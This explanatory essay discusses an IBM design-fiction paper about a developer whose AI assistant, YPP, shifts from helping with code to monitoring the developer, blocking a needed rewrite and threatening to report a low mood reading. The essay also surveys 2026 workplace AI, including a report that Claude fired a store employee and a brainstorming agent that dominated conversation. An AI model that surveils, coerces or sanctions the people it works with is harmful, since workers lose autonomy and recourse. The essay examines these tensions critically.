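# "Drinking Chai with Your (AI) Programming Partner": Michael Muller's design fiction on generative AI at work

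## The 2022 paper and what a design fiction is

*Drinking Chai with Your (AI) Programming Partner* (2022) is a position paper about office work with generative AI, which learns from examples, such as programs or texts, and produces new ones of the same kind. Its eight authors all worked at IBM: Michael Muller, Steven Ross, Stephanie Houde, Mayank Agarwal, Fernando Martinez, John Richards, Kartik Talamadupula and Justin Weisz. The paper centers on a short story about a software developer whose AI assistant starts out helpful and ends up enforcing company policy. The story has 28 numbered paragraphs, with the authors' notes beside them and a discussion afterwards. Muller, Weisz, Houde and Ross published a separate paper in 2024 with the same main title but a different subtitle.

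Muller and colleagues wrote the 2022 paper for HAI-GEN, a workshop on human-AI co-creation at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference (IUI), which met online and in Helsinki in March 2022. It appears on pages 107 to 122 of volume 3124 of the CEUR Workshop Proceedings. The organizers of *HAI-GEN 2022* (2022) wrote that they believed skilled people could benefit greatly from generative models as a source of inspiration, a tool or a creative partner. Weisz, a co-author of the paper, was one of those organizers, and HAI-GEN's *Organizers and Program Committee* lists Muller and Ross as committee members. So the people raising worries about AI at work in this paper also did research meant to make such tools useful. Their earlier workshop paper had dealt only with harms, and in this one they wanted to weigh benefits and risks together.

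Muller earned a doctorate in cognitive psychology at Rutgers University in 1983 and went into human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them. Muller has often worked in participatory design, where a system's future users help design it. After working at IBM Research from 1999 to 2025, Muller became an independent researcher.

### Predicting the next token

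The generative models behind the story work by prediction. Software first cuts a text or a program into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Take an unfinished line of Python:

`total = price *`

A model that has processed many programs will give a high probability to `quantity` as the next token, a lower one to `rate`, and next to none to `banana`. The software picks a token, adds it to the line and runs the model again on the longer line. A whole function comes out this way, one token at a time. In symbols, the probability of a sequence of tokens is a product of such predictions,

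P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the upright bar means "given". A model that translates Java into Python does the same, except that each prediction also depends on the Java original.

The tokens in this procedure don't have to be words. Muller and colleagues emphasize this because their story extends next-token prediction to predicting a worker's next action.

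People have to check the output of this procedure because a probable token can be the wrong one. Small errors matter more in code than in prose, since changing a few characters can alter what a program does.

### Translating old code, before ChatGPT

The story opens with a problem the same eight researchers had already studied twice. Large organizations depend on old programs, some written in languages such as COBOL, and the people who wrote them have retired or moved on. Somebody has to translate the programs into modern languages, and the researchers wanted to know whether an AI that makes mistakes could help.

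Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Perfection Not Required?*, interviewed 11 software engineers at their own company and showed each one a partly working prototype built around TransCoder, a model that translates between C++, Java and Python. The simplest version gave a Python translation of a Java function. A second version marked in red the tokens the model had low confidence in, and a third offered alternative translations for some of them. The sample contained a real error, the line `d[i] = i`, which was valid Python but made the function return wrong values. Two engineers spotted it by comparing the translation with the alternatives on the screen.

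Many of the engineers wanted such a tool anyway. They said they would review and test its code as they would a colleague's, and most did not think they needed to understand the model to use it. "My developer attitude is 'trust no one,'" one of them said. The group was small, with only 11 engineers discussing one function. None had come across a code-generating AI before, so they could only describe how they expected to use one.

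Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022) filled part of that gap with an experiment. In *Better Together?*, they asked 32 engineers to translate two data structures from Java to Python, one with TransCoder's drafts and one without, with half an hour for each. The engineers' code had 0.31 errors per line with the drafts and 0.63 without them. The share of methods (the functions that make up a data structure) that passed the tests rose from 34 to 51 percent with the drafts. This comparison excludes two engineers who gave up early when they had no AI help, so if anything it understates the benefit.

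The machine's drafts averaged 0.37 errors per line before anyone edited them. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the drafts, with a smaller amount from the engineers' corrections. The engineers' work had also changed from writing code to reviewing it.

TransCoder produced a correct translation 30 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the languages and on how many attempts it was allowed. The workshop met eight months before ChatGPT was released, and models now write code far better than TransCoder did, but people still have to review it. DORA's *Balancing AI tensions* (2026), a note on AI in software development, lists heavy verification work and loss of skill among the hidden drawbacks of AI coding tools.

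The team used fiction to explore what an employer might do with a tool some years later, when it can record and predict far more than code. Interviews and timed tasks are good for finding out whether a tool helps someone finish a job, but they are much less useful for this question because there is no such workplace to visit.

### Design fiction

A design fiction is a story, object or film set in an imagined world and made to explore what a possible technology would mean for people. Designers have also made them in the form of job adverts, product catalogs and openly fictional conference papers. Muller and colleagues wrote theirs as a story.

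In a 2012 Slate interview, *Bruce Sterling on Design Fictions*, the science-fiction writer defined design fiction as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change", a definition that researchers often repeat. A diegetic prototype is a device that exists and works inside a story-world, even if nobody could build it yet. The main one in the 2022 story is the AI assistant YPP, or "Your Programming Partner". The story shows YPP on a desk on an ordinary working day, rather than listing its features as a specification would, so the reader sees what it is like to have around and when it becomes irritating.

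The origin of the term is unclear. People tend to credit Sterling, who credits the designer Julian Bleecker. Blythe and Encinas (2018), in *Research Fiction and Thought Experiments in Design*, report an earlier use, in a 2003 paper by Alex Milton on a series of objects for men who had lost their partners, including one that slowly winds the sheet off a sleeper. They trace the practice itself back to Italian radical design of the 1960s, and see little agreement on what makes a design fiction good. According to *A systematic literature review of the speculative design process*, writers use "speculative design", "design fiction" and "critical design" so inconsistently that a reader may learn little from the label about what somebody did.

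Blythe and Encinas compare design fictions to the thought experiments of physics and ethics, which help people think carefully about a problem. A fiction may turn out to be an accurate forecast, but they are firm that this is not its main value. By that standard, it would be a mistake to judge the 2022 story by how many of its gadgets later appeared.

A thought experiment of this kind fails if readers won't go along with it. The designer James Auger calls the way designers engage an audience the "perceptual bridge". In *Speculative design*, Auger (2013) argues that designers must manage the speculation carefully to succeed, because people stop relating to it if it strays too far from what they know. Muller and colleagues created this bridge by setting their fiction in a recognizable software office, with a design document and a team chat channel, and introducing the disturbing parts gradually.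 They also gave YPP a stiff, robotic way of talking to avoid the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when a machine behaves almost but not quite like a human being. Auger lists the uncanny among the techniques a designer can use, but the IBM team wanted the unease to come from the workplace rather than the machine's voice.

*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) used design fiction to ask people about AI agents that stand in for their managers. The researchers thought the fiction let participants set aside the constraints of their jobs and talk about authority and recognition, which they normally take for granted.

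The reasoning in a design fiction is abductive. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used "abduction" for the step from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Deduction works out what must follow from given premises, and induction generalizes from observed cases. Writers on design use "abduction" more loosely. Muller and colleagues quote David Dunne and Roger Martin, who call abductive logic "the logic of what might be" and say that deduction and induction deal with what should be or what is.

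The story opens in a nearly empty office, with a question in the margin about why it is empty. A reader who starts thinking of explanations, such as remote work or layoffs, is reasoning abductively. Muller and colleagues reason in a similar way, but from the present to the future. They take an existing capability, such as predicting code, and ask what might follow if an employer applied it more widely. This produces possibilities without establishing how probable they are. Where they can, Muller and colleagues cite existing research to show that a trend may be heading toward one of their inventions, but this shows only that the invention is plausible.

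### Ambiguity and conflicting values

The unexplained empty office is also an example of strategic ambiguity, which means deliberately leaving details of a fiction open so that readers form their own judgment. Coulton, Lindley and colleagues, who treat design fiction as world-building, remark that it seems to have ambiguity "baked in". The 2022 story omits the characters' genders and the reasons for the developer's loneliness, and it leaves open whether certain jobs are held by people or software. A writer can only leave so much open, because readers need enough consistent detail to believe in the imagined world, but each detail the writer fixes leaves readers less to think about.

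Muller and colleagues consider ambiguity especially useful in stories about value tensions, which are conflicts between things that different people, or a worker and an employer, reasonably want from a technology. For example, an employer who has promised a product by June has a reason to log what the developers do all day, but the developers have a reason not to want to be watched while they try out bad ideas. A more accurate logging tool would make this conflict worse. If the writer said at the outset who was right, readers would have little to work out.

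The interest in values comes partly from value sensitive design, which Muller and colleagues name as one of their foundations, citing a 2019 book by Batya Friedman and David Hendry. In this approach, designers ask throughout a project which human values a system will affect and whose they are. They must also consider people who never use the system. A tool that records programmers at work affects its users, but it may also affect a colleague whose job the employer later redefines using those records.

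Nobody can report experience of a system that does not exist yet. Muller and Vera Liao had already proposed fiction as a way around this in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* (2019). Most people have met advanced AI in novels and films long before meeting it at work. Liao and Muller thought this could be an advantage, because values are fairly abstract and stable, and people can examine them in an invented setting. Some researchers regard it as a nuisance, since it may distort what people expect. Liao and Muller also distinguished design fiction from conventional design scenarios, like the prototype in the 2021 interviews, which draw comments on a tool that designers hope to build. A design fiction puts more effort into the imagined world and is meant to provoke.

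The authors ask two questions about any imagined workplace: whose perspective counts, and who holds power over whom? The questions come from feminist technoscience, a field that studies how science and technology are bound up with gender and power. The authors also borrow the phrase "stay with the trouble" from Donna Haraway, one of the field's best-known theorists. Here it means resisting the urge to declare an AI assistant simply good or bad. They say they therefore presented some of the tensions in a relatively neutral way, so as not to close complicated ethical questions too early.

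It is unclear how neutral a story can be. This one follows the developer's thoughts throughout, while the employer's side appears only in messages on the developer's screen. No manager explains the company's fears.

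## The story, and its step from predicting code to modelling employees

The developer, Tikaani, has been putting off a job on BiggerFin, an enormous financial application written in Cobol decades ago. AI can now translate the back-end code fairly accurately, but the user interface is harder because web technology and companies' ideas of good design have changed so much since BiggerFin went into service. Tikaani decides to tackle it today, partly to escape the loneliness of an office full of empty desks.

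YPP opens by promising "a good day, a very good day", then shows an advertisement for BerryBytes, a brain food from the office ByteBar that can reduce unwanted aftertastes. Tikaani, who has nicknamed the assistant "Y", points it to the design team's specification. YPP tells Tikaani to drink chai, and Tikaani takes a sip.

To turn the specification into an architecture, YPP needs a set of examples, and it recommends categories such as large financial institutions. BiggerFin is one, but its new service offers micro-loans to people and small businesses. Tikaani would rather rely on a colleague's experience. Nobody is nearby to ask, so Tikaani has YPP list how many financial projects each team member has worked on, and chooses Yu, who has worked on 20. Yu was once Tikaani's mentor, and they used to trade ironic comments over tea. YPP accepts the choice. Tikaani also rejects its advice on how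 finely to divide the software, but follows its advice on what to optimize.

YPP predicts that Tikaani will want the usual JupyterGen notebook, a document that mixes code and notes. It opens one and fills it with libraries, draft documentation and code, some of it only in outline. It flags the code it has least confidence in, and Tikaani edits that. The work is faster than it used to be and has fewer bugs, but it is a little boring, and Tikaani misses the days when people solved their own coding problems. YPP awards Tikaani five BerryByte points, passes on good wishes from CyberHR, the personnel department, and again tells Tikaani to drink chai.

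During the review, YPP suggests a commercial module that would run 20 percent faster but usually costs $5,000 to $8,000 in license fees. Tikaani polls colleagues through a network that links everyone's assistants. Five of the six who respond say release 15.3 is stable, and one says 15.1. YPP reports that 82 percent of projects got approval for the package this year and estimates Tikaani's chance at 90 percent. Tikaani has YPP draft the request, makes two corrections and sends it.

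Then Tikaani finds a serious mistake. One module ignores that micro-finance clients often have little collateral and incomplete credit histories, so Tikaani starts rewriting it from scratch. YPP points out that the recommended module comes from an existing library. Tikaani keeps typing, and YPP estimates that the rewrite will take Tikaani 3 to 5 hours and the testers another 2 to 4, with a 34 percent risk of bugs. Tikaani must write a rationale and work on something else while the rationale goes to the team lead and possibly further up. Management may then review Tikaani's user profile and change it. Tikaani sighs, writes the rationale and moves on.

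An offer from CyberHR appears. Under BOGIE, or "Buy Out Generative Image of Employee", Tikaani could help create "a virtual you", which the company would train on Tikaani's work records and own. The company would pay 150 percent of base pay for the 12 months of development, as a bonus when that period and Tikaani's employment end. The message blocks the screen until Tikaani picks "I'm interested" or "Ask me later". Tikaani is almost ready to accept. The work is lonelier now that Yu has taken the buy-out and been replaced by a virtual employee, v-Yu, but it is still interesting when it goes well, so Tikaani declines.

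YPP tells Tikaani, "Drink chai." Tikaani glares at the screen. YPP repeats the instruction and adds that Tikaani is at 46 percent, that having a good day "is an employee responsibility", and that YPP must report to management if the reading falls below 40 percent. Tikaani begins to recall something Yu suggested just before leaving, but YPP interrupts, and the reading is now down to 42 percent.

In the story's last paragraph, Tikaani gulps the chai, braced for its metallic aftertaste, and the reader learns that CHAI stands for Computer-Human Adaptive Intracellular. The drink carries short-lived "virobots", which report to CyberHR and correct employees' health and mood toward a target profile. The company generated the profile from the biosignals of productive, long-serving staff. Tikaani feels dizzy for a moment as the virobots cross into the brain, then feels calm and expects a very good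 day after all.

### How the story works on a reader

Several details mean more on a second reading. The advertisement mentions aftertastes 26 paragraphs before the chai turns out to have one. Tikaani chooses Yu's projects in paragraph 6, but the reader doesn't learn until paragraph 24 that Yu has gone and that the company built the replacement from Yu's work records. YPP was already generating new work from Yu's old work when Tikaani made that friendly choice.

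YPP announces most of its messages before delivering them, with phrases like "Greetings follow", "Recognition follows" and "Full disclosure follows". The warning about Tikaani's user profile comes in the same format as the morning greeting. Because YPP's voice stays the same while its role changes, it is hard to tell when it stopped helping. The story uses "they" for Tikaani and no pronoun for Yu, so readers can't easily attribute Tikaani's compliance or Yu's departure to gender.

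The notes run in a column beside the text. Some cite research or name a feature of the interface, and others are questions. During the rewrite, one note calls human contextual knowledge "uniquely informative", but in the next two the human "is violating work norms" and "is stubborn". These two notes are the closest the paper comes to a manager's view of the episode. After Tikaani gives in, a note describes the AI as "a projection of executive policy and power".

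The notes do make the story somewhat less ambiguous. For example, a note beside the BOGIE offer raises the question of whether CyberHR had sensed Tikaani's frustration and judged it a good moment to propose a buy-out. Many readers would have wondered about the timing without the note.

### From code to employees

The paper's keywords include code-as-instance, activity-as-instance and employee-as-instance. Muller and colleagues don't define these terms, but the story has a clear case of each. An instance is a new example of a class that a model has learned. YPP's draft modules are instances of code. When YPP predicts that Tikaani will want JupyterGen, it generates an instance of activity, the next thing this worker would do. v-Yu is an instance of an employee, generated by the company.

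What links them is the idea of treating a worker's actions as tokens. The argument, which Muller and colleagues don't set out formally, has five steps:

1. A generative model can learn from many sequences and continue a new one.
2. An employer can record a person's work as a sequence of actions.
3. A model trained on such records can therefore predict a worker's next action.
4. With enough records of one person, it can go on predicting, action after action, and so do the work as that person would have done it.
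5. The employer can therefore replace the person with the model.

Coding tools had already shown that models can continue a sequence. Recording work in the same form is the tokenization of work. A log of Tikaani's morning might read:

`open spec → choose Yu's projects → set granularity to micro → accept weights → ?`

A model with a year of such logs would give `open JupyterGen` a high probability. The formula is the same as for text, with actions in place of words.

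Deciding what counts as one action is difficult. A computer can log every click, but a click on "OK" could belong to almost any task, while "modernize BiggerFin" is too broad to predict anything useful from. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) describes one way to find units between these extremes. An AI model works backward through a recorded session, cuts it into segments, and labels each by what the user was trying to do, leaving out the clicking and scrolling.

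The step from predicting an action to replacing a person is much bigger than the story makes it look. According to a note beside the BOGIE offer, the technology that predicted Tikaani's choice of notebook could also create "v-Tikaani". But YPP only had to choose between two editors, one of which Tikaani usually preferred. Doing the whole job takes a long run of predictions, and each mistake changes the situation for the next one. If a model got each action right 95 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get 50 in a row right only about 8 percent of the time (0.95⁵⁰). A model would do better than that in real work, where several actions may be equally good and it can go back and fix an error, but being good at predicting the next action is still not enough to do the whole job.

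Imitating a worker is also different from doing good work, because a perfect model of Tikaani would reproduce Tikaani's bad habits along with the good ones.

Muller and colleagues call the idea of virtual employees futuristic, because generative algorithms need a great deal of data and one person supplies little. An employer might be able to use existing methods to model how people work in general. Fitting such a model to one person would take further research, and they leave open whether anyone should want a model of an individual.

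The micro-finance episode suggests a problem that more data might not solve. Tikaani knows something about the borrowers that YPP had not learned from its examples, and it matters more than any coding habit. If this knowledge had never affected Tikaani's recorded work before, a model trained on those records would have missed the mistake too. YPP's warning has a similar gap, since it includes 5 to 9 hours of extra labor and a risk of bugs but doesn't estimate the consequences of keeping a module that misjudges borrowers.

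Tikaani could still be replaced. Company policy requires a written rationale for the rewrite, and under BOGIE the company automatically uses work records as training data. If the rationale counts as a work record, each time Tikaani corrects YPP and explains why, the company gains some of the knowledge v-Tikaani would otherwise lack.

With the chai, the company applies the technique behind BOGIE in reverse, adjusting Tikaani to fit a model of a productive employee rather than adjusting a model until it works like Tikaani.

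### What exists in 2026

The first half of Tikaani's day is now ordinary. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new code, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. IBM sells an AI development partner called Bob, which works inside a company's systems much as YPP does. IBM advertises Bob partly for modernization work.

Kaoutar El Maghraoui, who works on IBM's Spyre AI chip, describes a failing like YPP's in IBM's *How AI is changing engineering work*. A model lacks context on the chip's finer points and can give "plausible-sounding but wrong reasoning", so the engineer needs to know the field to catch it. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect whom IBM also profiled, lets coding agents build entire new projects unattended, then works through the result piece by piece. Goodhart watches small fixes closely, and Goodhart never delegates the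 commit, the step that formally accepts code into a project's history. Both articles promote Bob, so they are poor evidence of how well it works. They do differ from the story in that Goodhart decides how much freedom the AI gets, whereas company policy decides how much Tikaani gets.

Some assistants already combine help with supervision. Burger King announced in 2026 that it was putting a chatbot called Patty into staff headsets. According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), Patty alerts staff when a soda fountain is running low and tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you. YPP can at worst refer Tikaani to management, but at a San Francisco store Anthropic's Claude was the manager and fired an employee, as Perrigo reported in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026).

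The closest match to activity-as-instance is a program at Meta. In April 2026 the company began installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, so that it could train AI agents to use computers as people do. In a memo to staff, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents do most of the work and people steer and check them. Platformer reports that Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews, but gave staff no way to opt out on a work laptop. Meta did not run the program in Europe because of privacy and labor law there. In the same week the company confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

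More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the program, some of whom feared they were training their replacements. Meta paused it in June, as Washenko reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026), after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, which included private conversations. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the program was still suspended two months later, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the recordings. So an employer has collected this kind of data on a large scale, but we don't know whether the data was useful. Meta wanted to teach models general skills, such as choosing from a dropdown menu, and had announced no plan to model particular people.

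Researchers have tried predicting individuals' actions directly. In one example from *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), a person was switching between a cricket match and charts of a machine-learning experiment. The model correctly predicted that the person would watch the match full-screen, leave full-screen mode and go back to the charts. It then wrongly predicted that they would end up in the YouTube comments, when they actually returned to the match and then to the charts again. That prediction scored 0.52 against the real actions, and another attempt scored 0.72. Predictions of this quality might help an assistant get the right window ready, but they fall well short of what a virtual employee would require.

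There is little evidence for employee-as-instance. Hou's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (2026) gives the most specific case. A gaming media company in the Chinese province of Shandong made an AI double of an employee who had resigned, with that person's consent. The double answers routine questions, organizes spreadsheets, prepares slides and sends calendar invitations. The account relies on one anonymous source at the company, who admitted that the double was not as smart as the original. Qian and Yu's *When workers become 'skills'* (2026) mentions other Chinese firms that reportedly train digital workers on former employees' chat histories and documents, but it relies on press coverage. A better-documented case involves a chief executive who chose to be imitated and kept his job. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports that Jeremy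 Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his own interviews, writing and internal communications, then let more than 1,000 employees talk to it.

The shortage of personal data has proved less of an obstacle than it looked in 2022. Zhou Tianyi, a researcher in Shanghai, wrote a tool called colleague.skill in four hours and released it for free in March 2026. A user uploads a colleague's chat logs, reports and workflow documents, and the tool produces an agent that mimics how the colleague worked and wrote. A general model supplies most of the ability, so the files need only add what is particular to the person. For the same reason, an employer who only wants code may not need a model of any particular programmer. The individual's records can add local knowledge, such as what Tikaani knew about borrowers.

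That knowledge is also the hardest part to capture. Xiao Bo, an AI product manager whom Hou interviewed, argues that agents can't reproduce intuition that comes from years of experience, and that such a double stays as it was when somebody made it. Workers can also withhold knowledge. Within days of colleague.skill going viral, Deng Xiaoxian, another AI product manager, built a tool that removes the expertise from a document but keeps it looking professional. When China Daily gave it advice to open a feature article with a character in a specific, action-oriented scene, the tool changed this to say that an opening can take different forms, depending on the effect the writer wants.

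## Questions about control, collaboration, trust and ownership

Muller and colleagues follow the story with six value tensions, which they word as questions and leave open. How should an employer weigh surveillance against productivity? When should company "best" practice override a worker's choice? What should an AI teammate do, and how do we settle claims about replacing people with digital employees? Who should own the data behind such a replacement? Is Tikaani's team lead a person or an algorithm? Why is Tikaani so concerned with loneliness?

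### When help becomes intrusion

"Drinking Chai with Your (AI) Programming Partner" ties the surveillance question to particular paragraphs of the story, including some of the friendliest. In one, YPP guesses that Tikaani would want the usual notebook. To make that guess, YPP needed a record of what Tikaani had done on earlier projects. A manager could use the same record to see how often Tikaani ignores recommendations.

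Muller and colleagues ask whether we can tell "generative assistance" from "generative intrusion". The consequences of refusing are a more useful test than the data used, because both can use the same data. Tikaani could have turned down the notebook without consequence, but turning down the library module brings the approval process and the risk to Tikaani's user profile.

The employer has a decent case for some of this. BiggerFin is hard to modernize partly because everyone who built it has left, and a shared library would at least leave Tikaani's successors with code that other people know. But Tikaani is right about the borrowers, and the policy requires reasons from only one side, since nobody has to justify keeping the module. The possible change to the profile makes this worse because developers who expect a penalty for objecting will let more mistakes through. A company could keep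 the review, drop the penalty and require the lead to explain any refusal in writing.

### Implants, office music and the chai

With the chai, the company's control extends from what Tikaani does to how Tikaani feels. Muller and colleagues argue that this is less far-fetched than it looks. Doctors have for years implanted digital devices to treat hearing, hormonal and neurological conditions, and some of these devices change the patient's brain state. Applied Digital marketed VeriChip, an injectable radio tag that could let its user into a building. Employers have long played white noise or selected music to help staff concentrate, make them more engaged or reduce costly overtime. Muller and colleagues conclude that only four questions separate these practices from the chai: what psychological changes might become possible, how somebody would deliver them, who would control them, and whether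 we want such a future.

This is a convincing account of the employer's motive. An employer who plays music to shorten overtime is already trying to change behavior through mood. The comparison is much weaker on consent. The two brain implants cited are for epilepsy, and patients accept them as treatment, whereas Tikaani drinks because YPP will otherwise report the low reading to management. Office music is also a poor precedent, since workers can hear it, complain about it or wear earplugs. One of the cited studies, a survey of UK offices, has "individual music listening" in its title, which suggests the workers chose the music themselves.

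The question of how somebody would "deliver" the changes involves a lot of missing engineering. A seizure implant stays where a surgeon put it and responds to electrical activity in the brain, but the virobots would have to survive the stomach, cross from the blood into the brain, find the emotion centers, measure Tikaani's engagement and change it by the right amount. They also report by near-field communication, which normally works over a few centimeters. VeriChip is a weak precedent because it only identified its wearer. The paper calls it a "subdural" injection, which would put it inside the skull, but it went under the skin.

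Even if the virobots work, they might not make Tikaani more productive. The company based its target on long-serving staff, who may be calm because their work is going well. Tikaani is in a bad mood because of having just had to stop a necessary rewrite. The chai removes the mood, but the rewrite still waits for approval. It also calms Tikaani's loneliness, but no one returns to the empty desks. A note in the margin suggests that the treatment might benefit employees' mental health, which is probably the best argument an employer could make for it, though the argument would be stronger if employees could refuse.

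### The European ban on inferring emotions at work

The monitoring would be illegal in the European Union however well the virobots worked. Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. The Act's prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the European Commission's guidelines apply the emotion ban to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice patterns and keystrokes.

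The Act makes an exception for medical or safety reasons. CyberHR might try to use it because the virobots also monitor health, but it would probably fail. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), the Commission reads the exception narrowly and does not accept general wellbeing as a reason. Even a system meant to detect burnout or depression at work falls under the ban.

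The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions still stands, although amendments in July 2026 postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendments, explains that they rolled back nothing already in force and increased the number of banned practices from eight to ten.

According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, the ban does not cover emotions inferred from written text, or physical states such as pain and fatigue. The paper's note on whether CyberHR sensed Tikaani's frustration before making the BOGIE offer cites research on sentiment in social media. The ban would apply if CyberHR detected frustration from the way Tikaani typed, but not if it did so from the wording of Tikaani's rationale. The ban also concerns inferring emotions, so a calming drink without sensors would fall under other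 laws.

### Working with an AI, or under one

Muller and colleagues write that an AI teammate might assist, advise, monitor and sanction, and YPP does all four in a single day. An employer may like this because a system already involved in the work can catch problems early, but it makes asking for help riskier for the worker. When Tikaani polls colleagues about the finance package, Tikaani has YPP set Tikaani's status to "Blocked". That status is useful to colleagues, but a monitoring system could count it against Tikaani.

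Several of the same researchers later tested how an AI should behave in a group. They built Koala, an AI agent that joined brainstorming sessions in Slack, a workplace chat program. Six groups of three IBM employees had three minutes to come up with ideas on a topic and then chose the best three. One topic was how to get employees to use an HR chatbot. Each group worked first without Koala, then with a reactive version that answered only when someone addressed it, and finally with a proactive version. The proactive Koala drafted replies to people's messages, scored each draft from 0 to 100 for its value to the conversation, and posted those that scored high enough.

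In *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent*, Muller, Houde and colleagues (2024) traced the 171 ideas from the sessions with Koala. Koala proposed 124 of them and people proposed 47. The groups chose 36 as their best. A third of those started with Koala, but only about one in ten of Koala's ideas were chosen, compared with half of the human ones. Koala also helped develop other people's ideas. Both Koala and at least one person had acted on 28 of the 36 chosen ideas, compared with 39 of the 135 not chosen. Good ideas attract comments anyway, so these counts don't prove that working together improved them.

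In *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations*, Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) found that 13 of the 18 participants liked the reactive version of Koala best, and none preferred brainstorming without Koala. One participant compared the proactive version to "a pedantic student who wouldn't create space for others". Another said it felt as if the group had lost a race against the machines. Participants always used the proactive version last, so tiredness may have counted against it.

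Nine months later, 14 of the participants came back to try a revised Koala. It had a newer language model, instructions not to dominate, and a settings panel that any group member could use to make it reactive or to raise the score a draft needed before Koala posted it. No group made it reactive, so people's earlier preference for a reactive Koala seems to have been mostly about the constant interruptions, and less about an AI taking the initiative. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell which helped most.

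Participants rated the controls 4.46 out of 5 for usefulness, but sharing them could be awkward. One person worried that changing a setting had been intrusive, although the colleague affected did not mind. Another suggested letting only a few people adjust the settings, as with an office thermostat. Tikaani can tune the code YPP generates but has no setting for how often YPP interrupts. Koala had no power to report or punish anyone, so the experiments covered assisting and advising but not the other two roles.

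The role an AI is given may affect how people feel about their jobs. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, cite earlier research in which people found work more meaningful with an AI as a teammate and less meaningful with one as a superior. They also interviewed 24 people in IT, restaurants and healthcare in early 2024 and asked them to imagine working with an AI of their choice. Seven of the eight IT workers expected to keep their autonomy or gain more. The IT workers also expected to grow closer to their colleagues, because AI would handle work questions and leave people free to talk about other things.

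Tikaani's experience suggests a different outcome. Work questions gave people a reason to talk, but now Tikaani selects Yu's old projects from a table. One of the IT workers had a similar worry, that colleagues who believed the AI did all the work might "simply go to the AI". Five of the eight restaurant workers expected to talk to colleagues less because there would be fewer of them. The IT workers' optimism also comes partly from the question, which let them choose their AI. They imagined assistants, and few people would choose an AI that reports them to management.

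Muller and colleagues leave open whether Tikaani's boss is one of these AIs. YPP warns that the team lead may need to "auto-escalate" the rationale to "higher human management", which hints that the lead may not be human. Muller and colleagues point out that managers often interpret and modify company policy when they apply it. A human lead could read Tikaani's explanation, see that it was right and approve the rewrite in a minute. Software could do this too, but only if someone had designed it to consider the borrowers as well as the hours and the risk of bugs.

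An algorithmic lead could answer at once and apply the same rules to everyone, and some workers might prefer it to a boss who has favorites. A restaurant worker in the study by Ghosh and colleagues expected a robot colleague to be "super fair". But if Tikaani's lead is software, the first human to see the case may be a senior manager who has never worked with Tikaani and knows only what is in the file.

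### Reliance and compliance

Trust is not one of the six tensions, although it matters throughout the story. YPP points out the code it has least confidence in, and Tikaani has not had to correct YPP's architectural assumptions for a year. Tikaani seems to rely on YPP because its work has held up, but still reviews the code. Tikaani also deserves some of the credit for that record, having overruled YPP's recommendations twice that day before YPP wrote any code.

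A good record on past projects is weak evidence of how well YPP will work for a new kind of customer. YPP's confidence flags have a similar weakness, because a model can assign high confidence to a case that its examples never covered. The story does not indicate that YPP had flagged the micro-finance module.

Tikaani abandons the rewrite out of compliance, stopping because of the policy while still thinking the module is wrong. In a log, this might look much like Tikaani's acceptance of YPP's advice on what to optimize, since in both cases YPP recommended something and Tikaani went along with it. An employer who measured trust by counting accepted recommendations would count both as trust. A model trained on the log could learn that Tikaani tends to give way.

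It is hard to know whom Tikaani is trusting, because advertisements, HR messages and coding advice all come through YPP. The trust YPP earns with good code may carry over to the advertisements and HR messages. Tikaani checks with colleagues before requesting the finance package, but only two of the six who answer are willing to be named, so Tikaani cannot rule out that one of the other four is v-Yu.

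*Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (Weisz, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) found mixed trust among IBM developers in an internal version of the company's watsonx Code Assistant. The study surveyed 669 users in the summer of 2024 and had 15 users try the assistant's features on a small programming problem. Only 2 to 4 percent of respondents, depending on the type of output, used the assistant's output without changes. Many used it to learn something or to get ideas. One respondent would not trust the assistant on unfamiliar topics unless it was right nearly 100 percent of the time. People most need help with subjects they know too little about to judge the answers, which seriously limits checking.

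Some of the reasons for using the assistant had little to do with trust. Sixty percent of respondents said management had recommended it, and 64 percent felt a responsibility to try new IBM products. Most respondents came from a training program that required them to complete the survey. So the number of people using such a tool is poor evidence that they trust it.

The benefits were uneven too. About 57 percent rated themselves above the midpoint on a scale of how effective the assistant made them, and the rest were at or below it. One tester said that management now expected more work in each sprint, a short fixed period of development. Today's assistants are much better than the 2024 version, but that gives managers more reason to raise their targets. If targets rise too far, developers will have no time to check the code and will have to accept it whether they trust it or not.

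### Who owns the records, and who wrote the code

Muller and colleagues ask who should own the intellectual property rights in the data used to model a digital employee. This question is separate from who owns the finished model, which is the company under the BOGIE offer, and from who wrote a piece of code.

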